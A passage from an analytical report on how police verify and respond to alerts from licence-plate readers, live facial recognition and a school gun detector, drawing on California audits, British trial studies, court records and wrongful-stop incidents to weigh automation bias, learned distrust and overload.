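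Learned distrust is a better explanation, though the distrust is narrow and fairly sensible. It would be more worrying if people who had seen this plate several times also began to reject other alerts too quickly. Dispatch logs that recorded the time and result of each check could show whether this happened.

Ignoring alerts for this plate could still lead police to miss the wanted car. In Davis Vanguard's account, the alerts occur only because the hot list contains a number with an 8 where this driver's plate has a 9. If the wanted car drives past, the alert will show the same number as the false ones, and a dispatcher who relies on memory will dismiss it. Checking the photograph would prevent that mistake.

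Jalopnik asks what would happen if thieves took the driver's own car. The number with the 9 would then go on the hot list, but the cameras would probably keep reading it as an 8, so the alert would still be for the other car. A dispatcher who carefully compared the photograph with the other car's entry would find a mismatch and reject the alert. Police would then miss the stolen car unless the dispatcher also looked up the number in the photograph.

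### Flock's explanation

Flock blames the high error rate partly on how Roseville set up its cameras. The city had them photograph only the backs of vehicles to avoid recording drivers' faces. Flock says the hardware was also older, and the cameras were higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. It says its cameras read more than 96 percent of characters correctly in optimal conditions.

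That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because one wrong character makes the whole plate a misread. A standard Californian car plate has seven characters. If a camera reads each one correctly 96 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it reads the whole plate correctly 75 percent of the time (0.96⁷). Real errors probably cluster on dirty plates and in blurred pictures, which would leave more plates entirely correct, but the share couldn't exceed 96 percent.

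Roseville's unusual setup may well explain much of the problem. Jalopnik objects that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment, so it could have moved or replaced cameras that performed badly. Flock says accuracy has improved significantly since 2024, but the police haven't confirmed this because their data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete.

If accuracy has improved, Roseville would be a good place to test for learned distrust. Dispatchers should become more willing to pursue alerts as they notice the improvement, but only if they keep checking them. At least some staff evidently do, since the department has reported problems to Flock dozens of times and meets with the company twice a month.

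Roseville police also documented cars that the cameras failed to flag while officers were looking for them, including cars linked to mailbox burglaries and a break-in at a deli. Officers therefore had reason to trust the reader less when it gave no alert, as well as when it gave one. It is unclear from the accounts whether officers began watching for wanted cars more themselves.

### What Los Angeles officers recorded

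The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General looked at what officers did after alerts from in-car cameras in August and September 2025. After it removed duplicates, 5,911 plates remained.

| Outcome in the records | Number |
|---|---|
| "No action taken", or officer selected nothing | 4,575 |
| Officers' entries didn't match what happened | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered without incident | 337 |
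| Plate matched, but vehicle wasn't stolen | 161 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68 |

The rows add up to 6,323, but there were only 5,911 plates, so some cars must appear more than once. Many of the 1,182 faulty entries were made when several crews attended the same incident and each recorded an outcome, although only the crew in charge should have done so. The Inspector General warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

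"No action taken" covers 77 percent of the plates. The Inspector General says that officers had verified these matches as accurate. If so, they read the alerts, which would count against habituation as the reason they did nothing more. But the figure includes cases in which officers selected nothing, so it is unclear whether someone looked at every alert.

Plate alerts alone probably didn't overload most crews either. About 1,500 patrol cars received roughly 50,180 alerts over 61 days, or around one alert per car every two days. Cars in constant use would have had more, and duplicates arrived in bursts when several cars converged on a scene. Other work might have overloaded crews, though, and in that case not acting on an alert would often have been a sensible way to prioritize.

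Officers may have left some alerts alone because they distrusted them, but the review can't show how justified that distrust was, because it doesn't report how many alerts officers marked as misreads. To tell distrust apart from officers putting other calls first, the department would need to combine each officer's history of false alerts with records of whether the crew was already on a call. Distrust would be the better explanation if officers who had recently received several false alerts acted on alerts less often than their colleagues, even on quiet shifts.

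### When the plate is right and the record is wrong

The 161 alerts in Los Angeles are the clearest evidence from these cities that an alert can be false even when an officer verifies the plate correctly. For example, the Inspector General noted that a delay can leave a car on the hot list after police have recovered it.

The software read the plates in these alerts correctly, so the officers' agreement with its readings isn't evidence of automation bias. Officers would be wrong, however, to treat a matching plate as proof that a car is stolen.

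Checking the state database again may not expose an outdated entry. Los Angeles has civilian staff on duty around the clock to enter and remove its own records of stolen cars, but they can't remove another agency's. An officer's ability to avoid a wrongful stop may therefore depend on whether another city's agency has updated its records.

Press accounts have claimed more than these figures support. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes stops in its headline, but its text says that police "investigated" 161 people. Sims writes that police pulled over 161 innocent people. The review doesn't report how many alerts led to a stop. Officers could have cleared some cars by checking a record from the patrol car, or found them parked and empty.

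Some of the 161 alerts may well have led to stops, and the Inspector General warns that outdated records can cause wrongful detentions. Body-camera recordings could probably show how many of the alerts led to stops. The Inspector General reviewed recordings of stops that ended in arrest, but doesn't mention reviewing any for these alerts.

The 161 alerts came from in-car cameras supplied by Axon, though both articles link them to the city's decision to let its contract with another company, Flock, expire. Los Angeles police use Flock's software to search the data from those cameras, but a stale record would trigger an alert whichever company made the camera.

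No single error rate can be calculated from these figures. Dividing 161 by the sum of 161 and the 337 recovered cars gives 32 percent. If the 68 stops that led to arrests aren't already among the recoveries, adding them to the total lowers the figure to 28 percent. Both figures leave out misreads, which would raise the share of false alerts, and cars that officers didn't follow up, many of which may have been stolen. Dividing 161 by all 5,911 plates gives less than 3 percent, but this assumes that every other alert was true.

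At most, the 32 percent suggests that stale or faulty records were common among the correctly read plates that officers followed up.

### Oakland's million alerts

Oakland police have left alerts for stolen cars and stolen plates switched off because, according to Carscoops (2026), the department couldn't keep up with them. The department's annual report, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), cites the overwhelming number of alerts, limited staff and the daily load of emergency calls.

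The department counted 1,099,837 alerts in 2025, from 290 cameras and about 639 million plate reads.

| Type of alert | Alerts in 2025 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen plate | 620,331 | 1,700 |
| Stolen vehicle | 33,235 | 91 |
| Felony vehicle | 3,779 | 10 |
| Oakland's own lists | 111,587 | 306 |
| Other agencies' lists | 330,905 | 907 |

(The department's text gives conflicting figures for felony vehicles and for other agencies' lists. The table uses the ones that add up to its totals.)

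Switching off the stolen-car and stolen-plate alerts left only about ten alerts a day from official lists. The total of a million alerts evidently includes matches that the system logged but did not send to officers, who could not have ignored or become used to alerts they never received. The department says that the alerts "remain" deactivated, but does not say when it turned them off or how officers had responded to them before then.

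Overload is the explanation for a weak response that best fits Oakland, though there it led the department to make a decision rather than individual officers to change gradually. That decision resembles the cost-benefit calculation described earlier, applied to whole categories of alert. When officers have little time, alerts about shootings and carjackings may be worth pursuing while alerts about stolen plates are not, even if both are equally accurate.

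If each stolen-car or stolen-plate alert in Oakland took one person five minutes, a day's alerts would take roughly 149 hours, or nearly 19 eight-hour shifts. Spending two minutes looking at the photograph for every alert of any kind would take about 100 hours a day in Oakland, compared with about four minutes a day in Roseville. Oakland couldn't adopt Roseville's procedure for every alert without far more staff or far fewer alerts.

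### How many of Oakland's alerts were duplicates

Some of Oakland's alerts are duplicates, because a stolen car can pass many cameras in a day. Carscoops quotes critic Bryan Culbertson as saying that thieves had taken only about 3,000 cars while Flock sent 70 times as many alerts. His ratio fits 2025 less well than the second half of 2024, when official lists produced 212,625 alerts.

It also exaggerates the duplication. Of those 212,625 alerts, 187,129 were for stolen plates and only 23,179 for stolen vehicles. If Culbertson's count of thefts is right, there were about eight stolen-vehicle alerts for each stolen car, and some of those alerts would have been for cars stolen in other cities.

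A repeated alert can still be useful. If a camera flagged a stolen car yesterday and another flags it now, officers need the new alert to know where to look. But ten alerts in an hour for one car don't require ten separate checks of the theft record. The department doesn't report how many different plates triggered the alerts, so nobody can tell how much work it would save by grouping alerts by plate.

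Stolen-plate alerts outnumbered stolen-vehicle alerts by nearly 19 to one, and the department doesn't explain why. One possibility is that some victims of plate theft still drive with the remaining plate. The cameras would read it correctly each time and flag the victim's car. Officers would have good reason to distrust such alerts, but the department gives no figures on how common they are.

Almost a third of the alerts came from lists made by other agencies. Oakland often doesn't learn how these cases end. Some of these listings exist only to help investigators follow a car's movements, so the agency that listed the car may not want officers to act on the alert.

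### What the Oakland figures leave out

Some false alerts are likely in Oakland because the department's policy requires it to update the general hot lists only once a day, so a car may stay on its copy for hours after another agency has removed it. Under the policy, staff are to check each alert through the state's police network before enforcement and compare the car's make, model and colour as well as its plate. That check is practical for ten felony alerts a day. Oakland's annual report gives neither the rate of false alerts nor how often the check exposed one.

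In 2025 the department logged 425 cases in which the cameras had helped, with 162 arrests and 174 recovered vehicles. These figures show that the system can be useful, but they don't measure how often officers pursued a false alert or missed a true one. An audit of about 500 searches checked whether staff had entered a proper reason for searching, which protects privacy but doesn't test the alerts.

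Better evidence may already exist in Oakland, where policy requires officers to record every stop that follows a hot list alert, along with their reason for responding and the outcome. Publishing all the outcomes, including stops of cars that turned out not to be wanted, would at least show how many false alerts passed verification.

According to Carscoops, Flock's chief strategy officer, Rahul Sidhu, said that any department with limited resources would find so many alerts difficult to handle. But the loose matching that flagged the Range Rover also adds to the work of checking them. The company representative quoted by Schneier said that Flock tries to train officers to catch the errors.

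Flock is working on a feature that would let Oakland receive stolen-car and stolen-plate alerts only when there are fewer calls for service. The feature could test the overload explanation. If overload was the only problem, officers should respond well to the restored alerts during quiet hours. If they respond poorly even when they have time, and the alerts are mostly wrong, distrust would be a more likely explanation. If they respond well at first but less over time, even though the alerts are mostly right, habituation would be a serious possibility.

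## Officers observed using live facial recognition

California's plate reader records show what officers entered after an alert, but not how they decided. Researchers watched officers make these decisions during the first long-running British trials of live facial recognition. *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, combines a study of six London deployments by the Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019 with a separate study of seven deployments by South Wales Police in 2017 and 2018. The researchers observed for more than 50 hours in London and 35 in Wales, mostly beside the officers who received the alerts. The software has improved since, but this is still the closest thing to direct observation of police verifying alerts.

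### Who judged an alert, and in what time

Alerts went to a van or control room where two operators usually worked. They compared the camera image of the passer-by with the watchlist photo, looking at features such as the eyes, jaw and hairline. Some also considered the offence, although it has no bearing on whether two faces match. If the operators thought the faces matched, they radioed a description to officers on the street, who stopped the person and asked for identification or took fingerprints with a mobile scanner.

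Fussey and Murray (2019) write in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* that operators were supposed to judge matches "on the balance of probability", meaning that a match should be more likely right than wrong. At Stratford, in east London, they had only seconds to decide because the street officers stood almost beneath the cameras, and anyone who triggered an alert was already walking past them. If the officers had stood further away, the operators would have had longer, but it would have been easier to lose the person in the crowd.

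In Soho, the radios and tablets failed, so an officer decided almost instantly to jump out of the van and chased the wrong person across Leicester Square. When the team looked at the pictures again, they saw that the face on the watchlist had moles that the chased person's face lacked, and that the eyes were a different colour.

### What London officers accepted

Officers judged 42 alerts in London and accepted 26 of them.

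| Deployment | Alerts judged | Accepted | Stopped, right person | Stopped, wrong person | Lost in the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
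| Total | 42 | 26 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

Only 8 of the 22 people they stopped were the person on the watchlist, or 36 percent, which falls short of the balance of probability. (With so few stops, officers whose judgements were right exactly half the time would do this badly about once in seven tries.)

Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected. If all 16 alerts were false, officers caught 16 false alerts and missed 14, a miss rate of 47 percent. If any of the 16 were true, the miss rate was higher. The check still raised the share of true alerts from 21 percent to 36 percent, again assuming that every rejection was correct and leaving out the four people who got away.

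The press made the results sound worse. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) said that the system was 81 percent inaccurate and that police wrongly stopped the people it misidentified. The 81 percent covers every alert except the eight that an identity check confirmed, so it includes people officers never stopped. The Metropolitan Police criticized the findings, although it had declined to respond to a draft.

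### Why they accepted so many

Fussey and colleagues describe officers' deference to the system as largely habitual. They heard operators read out high similarity scores, and in several London cases a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. Briefings encouraged this trust. One officer told colleagues that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", though officers were also told in briefings never to treat an alert alone as proof of a match. The operators' views were more nuanced, according to Fussey and Murray, so blind faith can't fully explain the deference.

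Some apparent automation bias was closer to an informal rule. When London operators disagreed about a match, they always settled it by trying to stop the person. They sometimes radioed a description while still deciding, to gain time, and each time the street team tried to stop the person, even if the operators ended up rejecting the match. Operators may also have regarded the stop as the real check, since a driving licence or fingerprint would show whether the match was correct. Accepting a doubtful alert then has little consequence for the operator, though it may matter more to the person stopped.

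Boredom may also have contributed. At the second Stratford deployment, the system produced one alert in ten hours. The alert was false, but officers accepted it. Fussey and colleagues suggest that officers welcome a rare alert after a tedious day and that this can make them more likely to accept the software's match, though one alert isn't enough to test the idea.

In Romford, street officers had handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. They never rejected a match that the operators had accepted, but they often overruled the operators' decisions not to stop someone. On the second Romford day, officers with handhelds made the deciding judgement at least five times and were wrong three times. One of the three errors involved a 14-year-old in school uniform, whom five plain-clothes officers surrounded and led by the wrists into a side street. The operators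 then judged the match not credible.

The devices were meant to add a second check before a stop, but in practice they gave officers another opportunity to make one. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 30 percent of false alerts, independently. If both must agree before a stop, 9 percent of false alerts lead to stops. If either can act alone, 51 percent do, which is worse than the 30 percent with a single checker.

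Trusting a high score wasn't foolish, to judge from the alert-by-alert results for Soho and Romford. Seven alerts scored 0.61 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Six were correct, and officers rejected the seventh without an identity check. All nine wrongful stops at those sites followed scores of 0.60 or less. Had the police set the alert threshold at 0.61 instead of 0.55, they would have avoided all nine, at the cost of two correct matches that scored 0.56. (It is easy to pick a good threshold afterwards, and this one might do worse on another crowd.)

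More careful deliberation might not have helped either. In Soho, one operator decided that a match was wrong because the two faces differed too much in age, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the person, who was wanted. In Romford, control room operators rejected a correct match that street officers had acted on. Operators had rejected, or were about to reject, the matches for two of the eight people whom the system is known to have identified correctly.

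### Did false alerts make officers more sceptical?

London officers accepted the first seven alerts, and six of those were false. They did not reject an alert until the first day in Soho, when the system matched a passer-by to a picture of a much older woman. From then on they rejected 16 of 35 alerts.

Fussey and colleagues call the rise in rejections slight. Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts but none of the first seven. Random ordering would produce that about one time in 40, so the rise may be real, although dividing the alerts at the first rejection exaggerates it. The rise didn't continue, as officers rejected six of nine alerts on the second Soho day but only two of eight at the next deployment.

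Officers had by then seen several stops go wrong, and learning to distrust the alerts would explain the change. But some later alerts were also easier to reject, including two in Soho that matched people to someone of the opposite sex. The watchlist had grown from a few hundred people to more than 2,000, and the sites and equipment had changed. Officers also didn't always get clear feedback. The first person they stopped in Soho was not the person on the watchlist but turned out to be wanted for something else, so the false alert ended in an arrest.

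A clearer case of distrust comes from South Wales. One operator grew visibly frustrated because his van was getting so few correct alerts, while colleagues elsewhere in the city centre found and arrested several wanted people. He came to trust the alerts less. All the vans were working on the same day, so his own experience seems to have mattered more than the system's overall record. (Fussey and colleagues say that this happened despite his "habituation to the system", by which they mean familiarity.)

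One man's frustration shows that distrust can develop within a shift, but not how common that is or whether he went on to reject true alerts. The researchers' presence may also have made operators more careful than usual, and officers in a trial may have been keener to show that the system worked. Still, the London and South Wales teams collected most of their data before comparing results, which makes it less likely that either saw deference only because the other had.

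### Thousands of alerts in South Wales

South Wales Police's first system was much more prone to false alerts. At the Champions League final in Cardiff in 2017, it produced 2,632 alerts over four days, and operators accepted 78 of them, or 3 percent. Many of the watchlist pictures were of poor quality. Alerts could also arrive 90 seconds late, when someone walking at an ordinary pace would be more than 100 metres away, so there was sometimes little point in acting even on a good match. The researchers saw operators become bored and frustrated.

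The force responded by raising the alert threshold from 0.55 to 0.60 for the next event, according to *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018), a study that the force funded. That produced very few alerts, so the force lowered the threshold to 0.57 and later settled on 0.59. It also stopped using poor watchlist pictures and brought in a new version of the software.

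| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,710 | 146 |
| Operators judged correct | 94 (3%) | 38 (26%) |
| Operators judged false | 1,962 (72%) | 72 (49%) |
| Outcome unknown | 654 (24%) | 36 (25%) |
| Arrests | 4 | 14 |

By the Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018, operators were accepting 46 percent of alerts. Davies and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new software and to operators' growing familiarity with its settings. They are probably right, since arrests rose even as alerts fell. But they counted an alert as correct if the operator accepted it, so the figure would also have risen if operators had merely become more trusting of the system.

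A comparison with London suggests that local practice matters. Both forces were by then using the same software from the Japanese company NEC. London officers accepted 62 percent of alerts, while South Wales operators accepted 35 percent of those with a recorded decision. London's lower threshold should have led its officers to reject more alerts, not fewer. South Wales did not share London's custom of settling every disagreement with a stop, but this may not explain the whole gap because the forces also used different watchlists and watched different crowds.

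### Sceptics outside the vans

Officers with no stake in the trials were less impressed. *Policing faces* (Urquhart and Miranda, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 frontline officers from two unnamed British forces in 2018 and 2019. The officers varied in rank, age and length of service, and the interviews averaged 45 minutes. Most were sceptical that live facial recognition worked well enough to be useful. A constable with two years' service thought it might help identify thieves on security footage, but couldn't see that happening soon.

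The officers distrusted facial recognition, but they were discussing how police might use it, and their doubts could have come from news reports or from experience with other police computers. The interviews therefore can't show that false alerts caused their scepticism, or how they would have treated an alert about someone walking towards them. The London operators also had doubts, but still accepted most of the matches the system suggested.

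### What counts as a false alert now

British forces now share common definitions from the College of Policing. In a false alert, the operator decides from the pictures alone that the faces differ. In a confirmed false alert, officers speak to the person and find that they aren't the person in the watchlist picture. Both count towards the false alert rate per passer-by.

These definitions make the false alert figures depend partly on the operator's judgement. An operator who wrongly rejects a true alert adds a false alert to the figures, but one who accepts a false alert and then loses the person in the crowd adds none. A force whose operators accept alerts too readily can therefore look slightly more accurate than one with careful operators, if some of the people flagged get away.

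In Romford, the system correctly recognised someone whose case the courts had already dealt with. Officers stopped the person, found that they were no longer wanted and let them go. Under the College's definitions this would be a confirmed true alert, because the system matched the right face even though the record was out of date. It was a false alert in the wider sense used for plate readers.

### Essex in 2026

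Essex Police paused its live facial recognition deployments in August 2025 for an audit by Britain's data protection regulator and resumed them in April 2026 with software from Corsight. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which relies on an announcement by Corsight, 22 deployments since then have scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests. The company reports no false matches.

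If the count of zero false alerts out of 173 is right, it is a remarkable change from London. Even allowing for luck, it suggests that at least 98 percent of such alerts are true. But tests of the software suggest there should have been more false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found a false alert rate of 0.017 percent with 18,000 pictures on the watchlist. At that rate, scanning 353,000 faces would produce about 60 false alerts.

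Essex may use shorter watchlists, which give each passer-by fewer chances to resemble someone on them. If a list a tenth as long produced a tenth as many false alerts, there would still be about six on average, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 400. A stricter threshold could also explain the difference, though it would miss more wanted people. In separate tests by Cambridge University, false matches were extremely rare, but the system identified just over half of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89 percent in the laboratory's test. Biometric Update doesn't give the length of the watchlists or the threshold that Essex used on the street, so it isn't clear which explanation is right.

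The number of arrests doesn't show how accurate the alerts were. Officers made 86 more interventions than arrests, but some of those interventions may have followed correct alerts, because watchlists can include missing people and others whom police want to find but not arrest, and some entries may have been out of date. An arrest can also follow a false alert, as happened in the Soho stop.

Essex's result is far better than the official benchmark requires. Biometric Update reports that College guidance treats a false alert rate of about 1 in 1,000 passers-by as acceptable. For 353,000 faces, that would allow about 353 false alerts. With 173 true alerts, a system could therefore meet the guideline even if about two in three of its alerts were false.

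### When officers hardly ever see a false alert

When nearly every alert is true, officers have little reason to distrust them, and accepting a false one should become the more likely mistake. Davies and colleagues found that operators' confidence rose after the new software arrived in South Wales, which gives some support to the first claim. The evidence for the second comes more from the laboratory experiments with rare mismatches, which had mixed results.

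The Essex figures are consistent with the prediction but don't confirm it. Under the College's definitions, zero false alerts means that operators never rejected a match because the faces looked different. They may have agreed with the software all 173 times because it was right, or because they had stopped looking closely. Officers didn't intervene after 30 of the alerts, but that doesn't necessarily mean they doubted those matches, since people can disappear into a crowd and officers can be busy with somebody else. The College describes a test in which police staff join a watchlist and walk past the camera. This measures how many listed people the system misses, but not whether an operator would notice a false alert.

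The London observations are hard to reconcile with any theory that officers accept alerts uncritically because the system is accurate. Officers there accepted seven alerts in a row, six of which were wrong. They hadn't learned from experience that the system was reliable, because they had little experience of it and most of that was bad. Being told that it was reliable, and working under a presumption that they should intervene, may have been enough to make them accept its alerts. The later rejections are evidence that deference can change, but those officers had frequent mistakes to learn from. Essex averaged about eight alerts per deployment. If one in 100 were false, a team would see a false alert about once every 12 or 13 deployments, and an operator who worked only some of those deployments might go a year without seeing one.

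Even if 1 percent of Essex's 173 alerts were false and officers accepted every alert, they would make only about two wrongful stops. In London, 42 alerts led to 14 wrongful stops, even though officers rejected more than a third of the alerts.

The few people whom an accurate system misidentifies are in greater danger. An officer who has seen only correct alerts has good grounds to doubt a person who says the alert is wrong, because someone who really is wanted may say the same. The outcome then depends on whether the officer will trust a driving licence or a fingerprint over the alert.

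## Wrongful stops and what failed in the check

Lawsuits, police reports and official reviews sometimes show who saw an alert before a wrongful stop, what they looked at and what they left for others to check. Three incidents, two involving plate readers and one involving a school gun detector, are documented well enough to follow step by step.

### Denise Green and the plate nobody read

Late on 30 March 2009, Denise Green, a 47-year-old woman with no criminal record, drove her burgundy Lexus past a San Francisco patrol car that had a plate reader. The software misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which was on the hot list. Judge Sessions (2014) described what happened next in a federal appeals court opinion, *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*.

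Officer Esparza, who received the alert, couldn't check it properly because the photograph was too dark and blurred to read, he couldn't see the plate itself, and he and his partner already had a suspect in custody. He radioed the alert in case another officer was nearby, describing a dark Lexus and reading out the number, but never said whether he had seen the plate. He also asked the dispatcher whether police wanted that plate, and the dispatcher said they did and that it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

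Sergeant Kim heard the exchange, then saw Green's car go by and noticed that its plate began with 5SO, the same three characters as the wanted plate. The remaining characters in this plate format are one letter and three digits, so up to 26,000 plates could begin with 5SO. Kim decided that the stop was high-risk and followed the car while he waited for backup. He was directly behind it at a red light with nothing hiding the plate, but he didn't read the rest of it. He later admitted that if he had, he would have had no grounds to stop her.

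At least four officers took part in the stop. They pointed guns at Green, and Kim made her kneel and handcuffed her. He ran her full plate number only after officers had searched her and the car, and the result showed that the Lexus was hers. Green says the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, while the city says it was much shorter.

Kim had time to check the plate, and he knew that the reader made mistakes. The department taught officers that an alert alone didn't justify a stop. They were supposed to read the plate first, then confirm that the number was still wanted. Esparza took only the second step, and confirmed that police wanted the number in the alert, which wasn't the number on the car's plate. The department had no policy on whether the officer with the camera or the officer making the stop should read the plate. Kim assumed that Esparza had read it because Esparza hadn't said otherwise.

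Adding a second officer can make a check less reliable if each officer leaves it to the other. Suppose an officer who knows the job is his alone reads the plate 90 percent of the time, so the plate goes unread for 10 percent of alerts. If two officers each expect the other to do it, and each reads the plate only 60 percent of the time, it goes unread for 16 percent of alerts (0.4 × 0.4).

The grey truck should also have made Kim suspicious of the alert. An alert for a truck's plate on a Lexus could mean that a thief had switched plates, which is roughly how the city's lawyers defended the stop. It could also mean that the camera had misread the Lexus's own plate. Reading the plate would have shown within seconds which explanation was right.

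It is less clear how false alerts had shaped the officers' habits. Sessions writes that the reader made such mistakes "occasionally" in one place and "frequently" in another, but gives no rate and quotes no officer's estimate. Green's lawyer claimed that plate readers could be wrong as much as 8 percent of the time, according to ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*. If he meant 8 percent of all plates read, the figure doesn't show how many of the officers' alerts were false.

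### What the court decided

The trial judge ruled for the city without a trial, finding that Kim had made a reasonable mistake in good faith. The appeals court reversed the decision. The city didn't dispute that officers need more than an unconfirmed alert to justify a stop, so the question was whether Kim could reasonably assume that someone had confirmed this one.

American officers may generally rely on what colleagues tell them. Sessions wrote that Kim could certainly have relied on Esparza if Esparza had looked at the plate and wrongly reported a match. But Esparza had told him nothing about the plate on the car, so a jury could find that Kim should have checked the plate himself. A jury could also find that the officers had used excessive force.

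The court left it to a jury to decide whether the stop was unlawful, and it refused to rule partly in Green's favor without a trial. Still, its reasoning gives the officer who makes a stop a good reason to ask "Did you see the plate?", because a colleague's mistaken yes would give that officer better legal protection than having no confirmation.

### The two small digits in Plymouth

Divided responsibility is a weaker explanation for the stop in Plymouth, Minnesota, described earlier, in which a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM triggered an alert for 34 DTM. The officer who received the second alert looked up the record himself, found the car and helped stop it.

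The Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) corrects part of the first account, which blamed a theft from a dealer. The missing plate, 34 03 DTM, had disappeared during a photo shoot in Los Angeles, and the manufacturer had to report it lost. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* names the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department as the agency that took the report, and says the plate went into the system as stolen. According to the Plymouth police chief's statement in CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop* (2026), this happened on 24 June 2026. (Jalopnik also says that Plymouth police tracked the car for a week, but they stopped it only four days after that date.)

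The first alert came two days before the stop. An officer looked for the Range Rover but couldn't find it because the driver, the motoring journalist Joel Feder, had parked it in his garage. Feder gives this account in *I Reported on Flock's Cameras. Now I'm One of the System's Mistakes*, a podcast transcript from The Drive.

The second alert arrived on 28 June, just before noon. The officer who received it ran 34DTM through the national database and learned that it was a lost manufacturer's plate. He then found the Range Rover parked and empty outside a department store. He and other officers waited for Feder and his wife to return, and boxed the car in as they were leaving.

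Police therefore had two days to notice the extra digits and could have read them on the parked car. Feder writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* that an officer also showed him a close-up from the alert in which 34 10 DTM was clearly legible. But the officer had run the five characters in the alert instead of the seven on the car, so his search could only confirm that the faulty entry existed.

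The police chief told Feder that the officers hadn't seen the 10, and that he would have missed it too if he had been driving behind the car without a Flock alert. If he is right, officers would have made the error without the system's answer, so automation bias isn't needed to explain it. But an officer in traffic has only a moment to look at a plate, while these officers had a still photograph and a parked car. Reading "34 DTM" in the alert first could have made them less likely to notice anything else on the plate.

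The officers may also not have known that the small digits were part of the number until the manager of the manufacturer's press fleet explained this during the stop. Someone who doesn't know this could look at the plate and still think it matched. None of the accounts includes the number of false alerts Plymouth officers usually received, so it isn't clear whether earlier alerts had made them too trusting.

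According to Feder, the chief also said that his officers had done everything by the book and hadn't drawn their guns, though Feder writes that they had their hands on their guns. If the officers did follow procedure, the department needs a better procedure, because this one let them rely on a database search instead of comparing the plates. An *Independent Audit Report* (2025) on the department's plate readers, from eight months earlier, covered compliance with Minnesota's data law. It listed topics such as data sharing, destruction of records and access, but not the accuracy of alerts.

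Even after the officers understood the mistake, they couldn't correct the national entry, and the agency in California had to do it. One officer told Feder to drive straight home and leave the car there, because police in the next town would get the same alert.

Police later stopped a second journalist, Tim Esterdahl, because of the same entry while he was driving another of the manufacturer's cars, with the plate 34 08 DTM. He had read Feder's story and could explain the problem, but the stop still lasted an hour and a half, according to Pickup Truck +SUV Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026). Jalopnik reports that the officer tried to check the car's identification number but found no record, because the manufacturer had never sold the car. In Plymouth, the same kind of check had come back clean. An officer who has already stopped someone may therefore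 have trouble confirming that an alert was false, even when the driver cooperates and knows what went wrong.

### A cancelled alert that still brought police

Police came to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, over a false gun alert even though reviewers had rejected it within two minutes. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that looks for guns in security camera video. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old at the school who had been holding a bag of crisps.

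Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sent an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
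| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Trained safety staff are supposed to judge alerts and decide whether to call the police. The principal and other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only so that they know what is happening. But the principal opened the link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the Baltimore Banner's report on the findings of Maryland's inspector general for education, someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal tried to contact safety staff but didn't notice the cancellation until after police had cleared the grounds.

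In San Francisco, Kim believed that someone had checked the alert, but nobody had. The Kenwood principal didn't know that the alert there had already been checked. These mistakes can happen when an alert reaches several people but the result of the check doesn't, or when people can act without confirming that result.

The police could also have caught the mistake. Their own facilitator had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, and The Baltimore Banner reports that ten of the 15 people who received the notification were from the police department. The published timeline doesn't mention anyone at the precinct looking up the alert's status. It was after school hours, so the request went from the principal to the school's officer and then to the precinct by phone. By then it had become a report of an armed person, which sounds like something a witness has seen.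 In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the student says that about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him.

A rough calculation shows how much the missed message mattered. Suppose that one alert in 200 shows a real gun, and that reviewers cancel 99 percent of false alerts but mistakenly cancel 2 percent of true ones. A cancellation then lowers the chance of a real gun from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10,000. The principal was treating the alert as though the chance were still 1 in 200, and at those odds, calling the police about a possible school shooting would be defensible.

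School staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent had required a call to the police. The rest were not necessarily false, because a camera might correctly detect a gun on a police officer's belt and nobody would need to call for help. Such a record should still make staff distrust the alerts, but this principal took the alert seriously. That is only one decision, and the principal may have seen few of the earlier alerts.

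The school system described in-person training for administrators but produced no attendance records, so the inspector general couldn't verify that they had received it. This makes it hard to know whether the principal had learned the procedure and didn't follow it, or had never learned it.

### The Institute for Justice's list

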